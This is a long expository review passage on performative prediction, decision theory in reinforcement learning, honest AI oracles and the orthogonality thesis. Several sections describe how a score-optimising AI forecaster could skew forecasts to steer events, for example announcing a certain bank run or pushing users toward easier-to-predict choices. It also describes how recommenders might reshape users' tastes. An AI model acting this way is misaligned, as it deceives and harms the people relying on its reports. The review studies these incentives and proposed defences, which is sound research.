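Many learning rules, including some simple ones, guarantee that a player's average regret per round shrinks towards zero whatever the opponents do. Regret is how much more the player would have earned by playing its best single action in every round. If all players use such rules, the frequencies with which they play each combination of actions approach a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a set of probabilities for combinations of actions under which no player would gain by committing in advance to a single action.

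Suppose two players in Shapley's game spend a sixth of their rounds on each of the six combinations in the cycle. Each wins half the time, while always choosing the same number would have won only a third of the time, so neither has any regret. Each player also chooses each number a third of the time, as in the equilibrium. But the players never reach the three combinations in which nobody wins, which would come up a third of the time if they chose independently.

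In zero-sum games between two players, low regret also brings each player's average strategy close to one that guarantees the value of the game. Milionis and colleagues note that even then, play from one round to the next can cycle, move away from equilibrium or be chaotic. Knowing the players' average strategies is therefore little help in predicting what they will do on a particular day.

Reaching an equilibrium also doesn't mean that the players do well. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is the best response to any record of past play, so fictitious play leads both players to defect by the second round and keep defecting. It converges faster than in any of the other games, but each player gets 1 per round instead of the 2 they would get if both cooperated. In Shapley's game, the players never converge and every round has a winner, whereas in equilibrium a third of the rounds would have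 none.

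## Forecasts that change the outcome

Suppose an AI system's only goal is to report accurate probabilities. Every morning it forecasts how likely a bridge is to jam that day, and a radio station broadcasts the figure. The higher the figure, the more drivers take another route. After a forecast of p, the probability of a jam is

f(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p

A forecast of 60% would be inaccurate because publishing it would make the probability 30%, whereas a forecast of 40% would be accurate because f(0.4) = 0.4. A public forecast is honest if it matches what the forecaster believes after publishing it, so the honest forecasts are the fixed points of f.

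In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it false. Two replies in 1954 used fixed-point theorems, one by Herbert Simon and the other by Grunberg and Modigliani in *The Predictability of Social Events*. Let f be the function that takes an announced forecast to the event's resulting probability. If small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in that probability, f is a continuous function from [0, 1] to itself, so at least one forecast matches the event's probability once announced. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) points out that these proofs did not explain how to find such a forecast efficiently.

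The argument fails if the reaction jumps. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a Covid forecast. Suppose policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast probability of a wave is one half or more, and that the wave is certain without distancing and impossible with it. Any forecast below one half then causes a wave, so the honest forecast would have been 1, while any other forecast prevents the wave, so the honest forecast would have been 0. No forecast is honest, for the same reason that no definite prediction of the self-defying program is correct.

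Jumps like this occur wherever people act on a cutoff. For example, schools often offer help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence from Wisconsin that the real chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff.

### When honesty is possible but costs points

Forecasters are often scored by squared error. The penalty for a forecast of p is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. When the forecast can't affect the event, the expected penalty is lowest when p is the forecaster's real probability, so the rule rewards honesty. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper.

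On the bridge, the expected squared error of a forecast p is 2p² − 1.7p + 0.6. This error is 0.24 at the honest forecast of 0.40, but its minimum is 0.23875, at a forecast of 0.425. After a forecast of 0.425, the true probability of a jam is 0.3875. A system that minimises its expected error will therefore overstate the risk, even with an exact model of how drivers will react.

The reason becomes clear if the expected error is split into two parts:

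f(1 − f) + (p − f)²

The first part measures how unpredictable the event is, and the second measures how far the forecast is from the truth. Moving the forecast from 0.40 to 0.425 makes a jam less likely and therefore easier to predict, which lowers the first part by about 0.0027. The second part rises by only 0.0014, because squaring a small gap makes it smaller. A slight exaggeration in the right direction therefore improves the expected score unless the honest forecast is exactly one half or the event's probability isn't changing with the forecast at that point.

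Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that this problem affects every strictly proper scoring rule, not just squared error. For each rule, there is some reaction with exactly one honest forecast where a different forecast scores better. If the reaction is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, leaving aside forecasts of 0 or 1.

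The incentive can also be much more dangerous than a small exaggeration. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all come true. With the reaction they specify, the expected squared errors are:

| Forecast of a run | Resulting probability | Expected squared error |
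|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

A forecast that a run is certain has the lowest expected error. An AI that optimized only for its score would announce this forecast and probably ruin the bank, even though a forecast of 10% would have been honest and much less harmful.

A different scoring rule can help if there are only two outcomes. For any limit on how strongly forecasts affect the event, Oesterheld and colleagues construct a rule under which the best-scoring forecast is as close to honest as the designer likes. But the stakes have to vary enormously with the forecast. In their example, an expert could lose millions of dollars for a mistake near two thirds and only a few cents for the same mistake near one half. The rule also still favours one end of the range of honest forecasts, so for the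 bank it would reward either the lowest or the highest, depending on how the designer set it up.

When a forecast can affect which of three or more outcomes occurs, no proper scoring rule can guarantee that the best-scoring forecast is close to honest. In simulations with five outcomes and random reactions to the forecast, the distance between the best-scoring probabilities and the true ones averaged 0.10.

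### Stable and optimal models

Machine-learning researchers call forecasts that influence their own outcomes performative predictions. *Performative Prediction* (2020), by Juan Perdomo and three colleagues, sets out the theory and distinguishes two properties a developer might want in a model. A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower error on the data that results from its use. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error when each model is tested on the data that its own use would produce.

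In the bridge example, the stable forecast is 0.40 and the optimal one is 0.425. A developer who used 0.425 would see jams on 38.75% of days and conclude that 0.3875 would have been better. If the developer started from 0.5 and kept changing the forecast to match the latest data, the next forecasts would be 0.35, 0.425, 0.3875 and so on, each half as far from 0.40 as the one before. Retraining converges because changing the forecast changes the jam rate by only half as much. In the Covid example, the forecast alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

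Farina and Perdomo show that developers can avoid this by randomising over several models. If a learner's average regret (how much worse it does than its best single choice) shrinks to zero, a random draw from all the models it has used so far becomes a stable mixture, however people react. In the Covid example, such a mixture could forecast 49.9% half the time and 50% the other half. The wave then comes half the time, and no single forecast would have had a noticeably lower error on the same data. A single stable model may not exist, and even if one does, finding it can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, according to a 2026 proof that Farina and Perdomo cite.

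This is a weak success. A wave always follows a forecast of 49.9% and never follows a forecast of 50%, so each forecast is about as misleading as it could be. The mixture is stable only because it is compared with models that make the same forecast every time.

Perdomo proves that stable forecasts can match the true probabilities perfectly and still explain none of the variation in what happens. Suppose an event always happens with exactly the announced probability, so that f(p) = p. Every forecast is then correct, but a forecast of 50% has an expected squared error of 0.25, the highest of any forecast, while forecasts of 0% and 100% have no error. Perdomo argues from such cases that matching outcomes is too modest an aim, since a forecaster can do better by steering events. If the worry is that AI systems will steer events, these cases are a reason not to reward them for low error.

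The people who supply the data may also react differently from everyone else. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) consider an app whose existing users behave as it predicts while the wider population does the opposite. Its good record with existing users is therefore a poor guide to how new users will behave. The researchers find a trade-off between using predictions to change the world and learning about it.

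### An adversary who controls the weather

A forecaster is calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on 30% of the days when the forecast is 30%, and likewise for every other figure. Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that Bayesian forecasters with coherent beliefs are certain that they will be calibrated. He doubted that any starting beliefs would make a forecaster calibrated whatever the weather did, but he did not rule it out.

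*Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) shows that no Bayesian forecaster can be guaranteed to be calibrated. For any such forecaster, Oakes lets the chance of rain each day depend on that day's forecast so that the two never match. The simplest rule makes it rain if and only if the forecast is below 50%, so every forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points. This rule prevents any deterministic forecaster, Bayesian or not, from being calibrated.

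If this rule makes a Bayesian forecaster's predictions fail, the forecaster's beliefs lack a grain of truth, meaning that they assigned the rule zero probability. Adding the rule to those beliefs would change the forecasts and so create a new rule that the beliefs had left out.

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, found that a forecaster can escape by randomising. The adversary may know the forecaster's method, including the odds with which it will pick each figure today, and may see all past forecasts and weather. But it has to settle today's weather before it sees which figure the forecaster draws. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, give a short proof:

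1. Treat forecasting over a fixed number of days as a zero-sum game, in which the forecaster picks whole percentages and loses more the worse its calibration.
2. Suppose the adversary had to announce its mixed strategy first. The forecaster could work out each day's chance of rain from the strategy and the past weather, and announce it to the nearest percentage. Over enough days, it would be almost perfectly calibrated.
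3. By the minimax theorem, the forecaster can do just as well on average if it has to announce its own mixed strategy first.
4. Some randomised method is therefore almost calibrated whatever the weather does.

The randomising can be very slight. Dean Foster (1999), in *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem*, gives a method that chooses only between two neighbouring forecasts. Suppose it has rained on 6 more of the days forecast at 40% than it should have, and on 3 fewer of the days forecast at 50%. The forecaster can announce 40% with probability one third and 50% with probability two thirds. Rain would tend to worsen the first record and improve the second, and a dry day would do the reverse. With these odds the two effects nearly cancel, so the adversary gains almost nothing by choosing whether it rains.

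None of this works if the adversary sees the draw. People who react to a public forecast do see it, just as the more powerful Death foresees how the man's indecision will end. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, show that forecasters can still meet a weaker standard, which groups days with nearly equal forecasts. This doesn't require randomising, so it doesn't matter who sees the forecast in advance. If it rains only when the forecast is below 50%, for example, a forecaster could alternate between 49.9% and 50%. It would then rain on half the days, close to the average forecast. Foster and Hart argue that little is lost, because people should behave almost identically after almost identical forecasts. That is reasonable to assume of a traveller deciding whether to carry an umbrella, but not of a government that uses a strict cutoff.

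Calibration is also poor evidence that a forecaster knows anything. If rainy and dry days alternate, a forecaster who always announces 50% is calibrated, and so is one who predicts each day correctly. Stricter tests don't solve this. Foster and Vohra describe a theorem by Alvaro Sandroni, which shows that if a test reaches a verdict in finite time and almost always passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, then a forecaster who knows the test but nothing about the weather can almost always pass it too.

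### Keeping an AI forecaster honest

Some researchers hope to make advanced AI safer by building oracles, systems that only answer questions. An oracle trained only to predict past events gets no direct reward for influencing future ones, but *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes how it might learn to influence them anyway. It might search among possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score, or its developers might keep the versions whose public forecasts had come true.

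Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose scoring only the answers that nobody reads. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the oracle's answer from everyone, and an automatic process later scores it against what happened. Otherwise, people read the answer, and the oracle gets zero reward whatever the answer was. The oracle's best strategy is therefore to report the probability that the event would have if nobody read the answer.

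This removes the reward for manipulation, but the oracle now predicts what would happen if nobody saw its forecast. If the bridge jams 60% of the time when there is no forecast, the oracle will report 60%, and the probability will then fall to 30%. Armstrong and O'Rourke found the same problem when they trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When people read a prediction, a company made 70% of what it would otherwise have made, plus 60% of the predicted figure. If a company would have made 6 without a prediction, the network learned to predict 6, and the company then made 7.8. A published prediction of 10.5 would have been correct. The network's error fell to zero only on the predictions that were kept hidden.

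*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) objects that such an answer describes the wrong world as soon as somebody reads it. This objection is serious if the user wants to know what will happen, but less serious for warnings. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes, people who ask about future risks want predictions that will turn out false because somebody acted on them. A more practical limitation is that the automatic process must be able to check the answer. For example, the oracle can learn to predict whether a medical treatment works only if someone tests the treatment even when the answer stays hidden.

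Another approach is to ask for a separate forecast for each possible response. In the Covid example, the forecaster can report that a wave is certain without distancing and impossible with it. Both statements are true whatever policymakers decide. Boeken and colleagues prove that this works as long as the forecast affects the outcome only through the response.

A forecaster whose forecasts guide a decision can gain by influencing that decision. Hudson repeats an example in which one action succeeds with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.25. The user takes whichever action the forecaster rates higher, and the forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. An honest forecaster has an expected score of about −0.69. If it instead claims that the better action succeeds with probability 0.2, the user takes the worse one, whose result is easier to predict,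 and the expected score rises to about −0.56.

Hudson's solution has at least two forecasters compete. Each one's score is its accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, and the user judges each action by its most favourable forecast. If both forecasters understate the better action, either can raise its score by forecasting that action accurately, because the user will then take it and the accurate forecaster will outscore its rival. Making the world more predictable no longer helps a forecaster, since it would raise everyone's accuracy equally. Hudson proves that the user takes the best action in every equilibrium. In a simple simulated environment, this kind of training also removed manipulation that models had already learned.

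The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. The forecasters also have to actually compete with each other. Copies of one model often give the same answer, and two copies that always do so will each score zero whether or not the answer is true.

Boeken and colleagues suggest rewarding honesty directly, by estimating the gap between the forecast p and the probability f(p) that it brings about. Estimating this gap takes at least two outcomes. Suppose two similar bridges get the same forecast, drivers react to it in the same way, and jams on one are independent of jams on the other. Count a jam as 1 and no jam as 0, subtract each result from the forecast, and multiply the two differences. On average, the product equals (p − f(p))², which is zero only for an honest forecast. On the bridge with f(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p, the best forecast under this rule is 0.40. The rule can't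 be used for an event that happens only once, such as a particular bank's collapse, and it doesn't favour one honest forecast over another.

Having several honest forecasts to choose from is a problem even for a system with no incentive to lie. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that a purely predictive AI could in effect choose which of several self-fulfilling prophecies comes true. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest training methods that hold the outcome's probability fixed while adjusting the forecast. These methods tend to find an honest forecast without aiming for any particular one. In the bank example, repeated retraining ends at 10% if it starts from 55% and at 90% if it starts from 65%, so the bank's fate would depend on where training happened to start instead of on the system's preferences.

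Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) want people to control this choice. Their paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, proposes a predictor trained on a fixed dataset, with no reward or selection based on the effects of its published answers. For each answer it might publish, the predictor estimates what would follow. Separate code then uses explicit criteria, which people can check, to pick an answer that would come true. If no answer would come true, the code picks one with about the smallest gap between forecast and result. In the Covid example it would publish 50%, which would be wrong by 50 percentage points. Bengio and colleagues prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, provided that such predictors are rare at every level of accuracy and that training doesn't happen to favour them.

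Heitzig thinks a capable system could learn to exploit any rule for picking among honest answers, and would have the oracle report a range of probabilities instead. Whichever part of the range readers act on, the resulting probability must still lie inside the full range, and the oracle reports the smallest range that meets this condition. Such a range always exists, even if a small change in the forecast can cause a large change in how people react, and the oracle has no choice about which range to report.

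Under a mild assumption about how people react to ranges, the oracle's answer runs from the event's probability without a forecast to the honest forecast reached by repeatedly revising that probability. If a bank run has a 30% chance without a forecast, the oracle would report 10% to 30%, which excludes the self-fulfilling panic at 90%. Heitzig also offers a version that includes every honest forecast, but for the bank it would run from 10% to 90%. Bengio and colleagues' approach would let people choose criteria that favour 10%, which seems better for the depositors, as long as the criteria are sound and the system can't manipulate them.

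In the Covid example, the smallest such range is 0% to 100%. If the range contains any figure below 50%, it must also contain 100%, because a reader could act on that figure and the wave would come. If it contains any figure of 50% or more, it must also contain 0%. The full range is certain to be correct, but the oracle could have given it without knowing anything about the disease.

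## Reinforcement learning when the environment predicts the policy

People react to how a machine usually behaves, as well as to what it forecasts. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, give the example of self-driving cars, which are so cautious that some human drivers bully them. Suppose that in a trial, a car's software chose at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, and other drivers couldn't tell which. Careful days would probably have fewer accidents and slightly longer journeys. But once people know that these cars always drive carefully, some will cut in front of them, and careful driving will be slower and less safe than it was in the trial.

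An environment that predicts the agent's policy is policy-dependent, meaning that rewards or events depend on the policy itself as well as on the action the agent takes. Standard reinforcement learning methods assume that the environment is not policy-dependent.

### How a value-based learner chooses

A value-based learner keeps an estimate of the reward that each action leads to. If it always faces the same situation, it repeats these steps:

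1. Take the action with the highest estimate, or occasionally another one to check it.
2. Observe the reward r.
3. Move that action's estimate Q part of the way towards the reward, to (1 − α)Q + αr. The learning rate α is a number between 0 and 1.

For example, if the estimate is 10, the reward is 20 and α is 0.1, the new estimate is 11. When actions also lead to new situations, the learner adds the next situation's expected discounted value to the reward.

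An epsilon-greedy learner takes the action it estimates to be best, except for a small fraction ε of the time, when it explores. A softmax learner gives every action some probability, with more for actions it estimates to be better. Lowering a setting called the temperature concentrates the probability on the action with the highest estimate.

These methods work well if each action has a fixed average reward in each situation, because more experience then makes the estimates more accurate. In a policy-dependent environment, an action's average reward depends on the policy. When the learner acts on its estimates, it changes its policy, which can make the estimates wrong.

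### Two examples

Suppose there are two actions, A and B, and the reward for each is one minus the probability that the policy takes it. An epsilon-greedy learner with ε = 0.1 gets 0.1 from whichever action it currently favours and 0.9 from the other. Suppose its estimates start at 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B, and its learning rate is 0.5. It takes A, gets 0.1 and lowers A's estimate to 0.3. B now has the higher estimate, so it takes B, gets 0.1 and lowers B's estimate to 0.25, so it favours A again. Whenever it explores, it gets 0.9 from the other action and starts to favour that action, whose reward then drops to 0.1.

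The environment is Death in Damascus with a reward of 1 for survival and 0 for death. The learner takes each action about half the time but averages a reward of only 0.18 per round, because its policy strongly favours one action at any given time. A policy that always mixes evenly averages 0.5 and is stable, since both actions then have the same expected reward.

In Newcomb's problem, suppose the predictor can read the learner's policy but can't foresee individual choices. If the policy takes only the opaque box with probability p, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in that box with probability p:

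| Probability of taking one box | Average from one box | Average from both | Policy's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 90% | $900,000 | $901,000 | $900,100 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 | $500,500 |
| 0% | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

In every row, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one. If the learner changes its policy slowly enough for its estimates to keep up, it drifts towards taking both boxes until it earns about $1,000 per round. Each 10-point fall in the probability of taking one box costs it $99,900 per round, but the fall lowers both estimates equally, so the $1,000 difference between them remains.

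A learner that switches abruptly may behave differently. Once it favours taking both boxes, the opaque box is usually empty, so its estimated value for taking both drops sharply and it goes back to taking one. It can spend most of its time taking one box, but as long as it keeps exploring, it will sometimes switch back to taking both.

The result also depends on what the predictor foresees. In most versions of the problem, it foresees the choice itself with some fixed accuracy. Each action then has a fixed average reward, so this is an ordinary learning problem. With 95% accuracy, taking one box pays far more on average, so the learner learns to take one box. Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, found that unmodified learning algorithms maximise expected utility in a problem like this. The same learner can therefore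 act as EDT recommends if the predictor foresees its choices, and as CDT recommends if the predictor knows only their probabilities.

### Convergence only to ratifiable policies

Bell and colleagues call their model a Newcomblike decision process. Like an ordinary decision process, it has states, actions, a rule for the next state and a rule for the reward, but these rules can depend on the policy as well as on the current state and action. The environment can react to the policy in any way, whereas game theory usually assumes that other players choose best responses.

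A process is continuous if small changes in the policy have only small effects on rewards and events. Bell and colleagues think this is often realistic, because even someone with the agent's source code might have to estimate its probabilities by running it many times. A continuous process always has a best policy, though sometimes only a mixed one. There may be no best policy if the process is discontinuous. For example, suppose one of two actions gives a reward of p if the policy takes it with a probability p below 1, but no reward if p is exactly 1, and the other action never gives a reward. Raising p then increases the expected reward until p reaches 1, where the reward drops to zero, so no policy is best, much as in the number game.

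The main theorem covers learners that meet two conditions. The learner must eventually take the action it estimates to be best almost all the time, and if its policy converges, its estimates must become accurate for that policy. The standard methods Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA meet the second condition in continuous processes if the learner keeps trying every action and lowers its learning rate at a suitable pace.

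The theorem states that if the policy of such a learner converges, it converges to a ratifiable policy, one that takes only actions with the highest expected reward given that policy. Suppose the policy converged but the learner kept taking an action that was worse than another. The learner's estimates would eventually reflect this and it would stop taking the worse action, so the policy could not have converged.

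Bell and colleagues use Kakutani's theorem to show that every continuous process has a ratifiable policy, but that policy may be bad. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is always to take both boxes. In another example, one action's reward is always 1 higher than the other's, but both rewards are reduced by 100 times the squared difference between the probability of taking the higher-reward action and one half. The best policy takes that action 50.5% of the time and has an expected reward of about 0.5. The only ratifiable policy always takes it and gets a reward of −24.

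If the learner stops exploring, it only has to be indifferent between the actions it still takes. Every deterministic policy meets this condition, so a learner that stopped trying the two-box option early enough could keep taking one box and earning a million, but only because it no longer checked the alternative.

### Learners that never settle

A softmax learner can converge in Death in Damascus, but an epsilon-greedy learner whose exploration fades can't, because the only ratifiable policy is an even mixture. Bell and colleagues tested a softmax learner on a version in which surviving is worth 10, dying in Aleppo 5 and dying in Damascus 0. The best policy and the only ratifiable one is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time, which earns about 6.7, while always going to Aleppo earns 5. In runs of 5,000 rounds, the learner reliably found this mixture if its temperature fell slowly enough.

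Slow cooling doesn't always help. In Bell and colleagues' Repellor Problem, three actions are arranged in a circle, and each gives a reward equal to the probability that the policy takes the next one. When the policy is close to an even mixture, each action also gives a bonus that grows with its own probability. The even mixture is the only ratifiable policy, but if the learner slightly favours one action, that action's bonus grows and the learner favours it more. Bell and colleagues prove that a softmax learner almost certainly never converges on this problem.

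Bell and colleagues also had learners play rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that used the same probabilities as the learner. A win scored 1 and a loss scored −10. In five runs, an epsilon-greedy learner kept moving from one action to another in ever longer cycles, as players using fictitious play do in Shapley's game. Bell and colleagues believe that even the share of rounds spent on each action never settles, but they have not proved it.

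Even when the share of the time a learner takes each action settles, it can be misleading. For problems with a single state and fading exploration, Bell and colleagues prove that if several actions keep a lasting share, always taking one of them must be as good as always taking another. In Death in Damascus, always going to one city is as bad as always going to the other. A learner can therefore visit each city half the time, as the best policy does, and still die almost every day because Death knows which city it currently favours.

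Randomising over several policies only partly solves the problem. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, studies agents that draw a policy at random for each episode, in environments that react to the policy drawn. Even if small changes in policy cause abrupt changes in the environment, a simple learning rule approaches a mixture that, roughly speaking, no small adjustment would improve. But in one of Mandal's examples, for every mixture, some other policy would do noticeably better in the environments that the mixture produces. Farina and Perdomo showed that for forecasts, however, some mixture is always stable. The results differ because an agent's policy can also change how its actions lead from one state to another.

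### Planning for the worst case

An agent could instead try to model how the environment responds to each policy. But the environment may contain people and other AI systems that are too complicated for the agent to model exactly, so its beliefs may lack a grain of truth. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning designed for this situation. The agent's beliefs include a set of probability distributions, without assigning probabilities to them. The agent finds each policy's lowest expected reward across the set and chooses the policy for which this is highest.

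Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a simple agent of this kind in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. Each round, the agent works out the worst case for every policy on a grid that includes mixed policies, then draws an action from the policy whose worst case is best. When an observation rules out some possible histories, the agent keeps a record of what they would have been worth, so its later choices stay consistent with its original plan.

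The agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian learner in four simple tests when it was given only a single distribution. Aryal and colleagues then gave it a choice between two levers whose chances of paying out could change in every round. The first lever's chance was always between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second's between 0.4 and 0.8. The agent always pulled the second, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. It outperformed Bayesian agents that were each certain of one extreme combination of chances, which led some of them to choose the first lever. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second.

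In Newcomb's problem, with $10 in the opaque box and $1 in the transparent one, the agent followed the best policy, taking one box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55%. But it knew the payoffs and the accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn. It also had no set of possibilities to guard against, so its success came from comparing whole policies, which an ordinary Bayesian could also do. A reader of *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* similarly asks why Bayesian beliefs combined with a decision theory that chooses whole policies wouldn't be enough. The main reply is that Bayesian methods perform badly when the truth is not among the agent's hypotheses.

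The last task tests this more directly. One lever pays out 70% of the time and the other 30%, but in "risky" worlds the better-paying lever also has a small chance of costing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns no probability to the world being risky. Regret is the expected reward lost compared with the best choice for someone who knows the true world:

| Risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
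|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did much better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with a correct prior. In mostly safe worlds, its caution led to a regret of 39.6, the same as pulling the worse lever 99 times. Worst-case planning is therefore most attractive when a catastrophe matters far more than a long series of small losses and its probability is unknown.

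All four tasks have a single state and few possible outcomes, and Aryal and colleagues note that their agent's regret bound still grows in proportion to the number of rounds. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* gives a stronger theoretical guarantee for agents that face a problem like Newcomb's repeatedly. It shows that a sufficiently patient infra-Bayesian agent does almost as well as the best policy if the problem meets a condition called pseudocausality. The condition is roughly that any policy differing from the best one only in situations it never encounters must do equally well.

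This condition fails in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent and the predictor puts the million in the large box only for agents who would leave the small one behind. An agent that would take both boxes never sees the million, so it never encounters the situation in which it would make its mistake. If the predictor occasionally errs, the agent sometimes encounters that situation and can learn from it.

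Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, examine how much computing such learning takes. Each hypothesis gives only a range of possible results for each action, and an adversary chooses the result from that range. For one class of problems with linear rewards and constraints, they found an efficient learner whose total regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so its average regret shrinks towards zero. However, they measure regret against the best reward that the true hypothesis guarantees, which may be much less than the agent could have earned. Several slightly more general versions of the problem are NP-hard, so they probably have no efficient solution.

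### Searching over whole policies

An agent that learns the value of each policy as a whole avoids the drift in Newcomb's problem. If it tries "always take one box" for a while and then "always take both", it will find that the first earns $1,000,000 per round and the second $1,000. In Death in Damascus, it will find that choosing each city with equal probability does better than always choosing the same one.

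The difficulty is the number of policies. With ten states and two actions, a value-based learner needs only 20 estimates. But there are 1,024 deterministic policies, and about 26 billion policies if the agent can set the probabilities in each state in steps of 10%. The agent also can't judge a policy until the environment has had time to react to it. For example, a week of aggressive driving won't show what happens once other drivers expect it.

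An agent can reduce the search by improving its policy gradually. *Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual way of calculating which changes are improvements ignores how the policy affects the rewards and what happens next. In Newcomb's problem, that calculation treats the contents of the box as fixed, so raising the probability of taking one box by one percentage point seems to cost $10. But the change also fills the box in an extra 1% of rounds, which is worth $10,000, so the true gain is $9,990.

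In the experiments, methods that included these effects earned more reward than methods that looked only for a stable policy. But the guarantee is weak, because it allows a shortfall of about 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the agent's discount factor per step. This is also the most that an agent with rewards between 0 and 1 could earn in total.

Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the full effect of changing a policy by trying slightly different policies and comparing the results. They prove that their method gets close to the best policy in a reasonable number of steps if the environment reacts smoothly and the agent reaches every state often enough. The agent must also receive a bonus for randomising that is large enough to outweigh the environment's reactions. That policy is the best for reward plus bonus, and may not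 be best for reward alone.

### What the reward leaves open

A reward function usually specifies the reward an agent gets for each action in each state. In a policy-dependent environment, the reward function may not determine what a value-based learner will do, even if the learner's estimates are accurate. Suppose an opponent draws its actions from the learner's policy, and the learner gets 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and 0 otherwise. Always choosing a and always choosing b are both ratifiable, and which one the learner settles on depends on its starting estimates and chance. In the Repellor Problem, a value-based learner doesn't settle on any policy.

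Searching over whole policies requires a designer to specify which policies the agent may consider, which states it starts from and how long the environment has to react. It also matters whether the environment reacts to a mixture of policies or to the one the agent draws from it, just as it matters whether Death can foresee the coin toss. Worst-case planning requires someone to choose the set of possibilities, and a set that is too broad makes the agent too cautious.

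If a person assigns the rewards, that person's decision theory can affect what the agent does, as can the agent's own. *Approval-directed Agency* (Oesterheld, 2019) considers an overseer who scores each action by its expected value. In Newcomb's problem, an overseer who follows EDT and can't see into the opaque box would score taking one box higher, while one who follows CDT would score taking both higher.

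The reward function also doesn't specify whether the agent should try to influence its environment through its policy. A system that recommends videos can change what its users like. If it searches over whole policies for the one that satisfies users most, it may find one that makes their tastes easier to satisfy. A value-based learner doesn't compare policies by how they change users' tastes, but it may still change them as a side effect. A reward for user satisfaction is compatible with either method, so the designer has to decide separately whether changing users' tastes should count as success.

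## Goals that refer to the agent pursuing them

Many researchers think that nearly any level of intelligence can in principle go with nearly any final goal. Bostrom (2012) named this idea the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence, Bostrom roughly means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. On this view, an extremely intelligent machine could have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on an island.

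Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article from an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, supports the idea with a thought experiment. Suppose aliens offered us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we made. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make many. An agent that valued paperclips for their own sake could do the same calculations, so it could be just as good at making them.

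*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) explains how the thesis supports arguments that advanced AI is dangerous. If the thesis is true, making a system more capable does not guarantee that it will aim at human welfare.

The thesis is about which agents are possible, not which are likely. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects it because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive, so evolved intelligence comes with values. This is a good reason to expect evolved creatures to have certain goals, but it does not show that agents with other goals can't exist. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) gives the example of a species that works towards its own extinction, which is possible but unlikely to evolve.

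### What the thesis has to exclude

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends the orthogonality thesis at length but concedes that it is false if taken literally. He argues instead that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided that the goal is not too complex and does not refer intrinsically to the agent's own intelligence. A goal is too complex if, for example, the agent needs twenty years each time it checks what the goal is. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) goes too far when it claims, without qualification, that an arbitrarily intelligent system can have arbitrary final goals "without contradiction".

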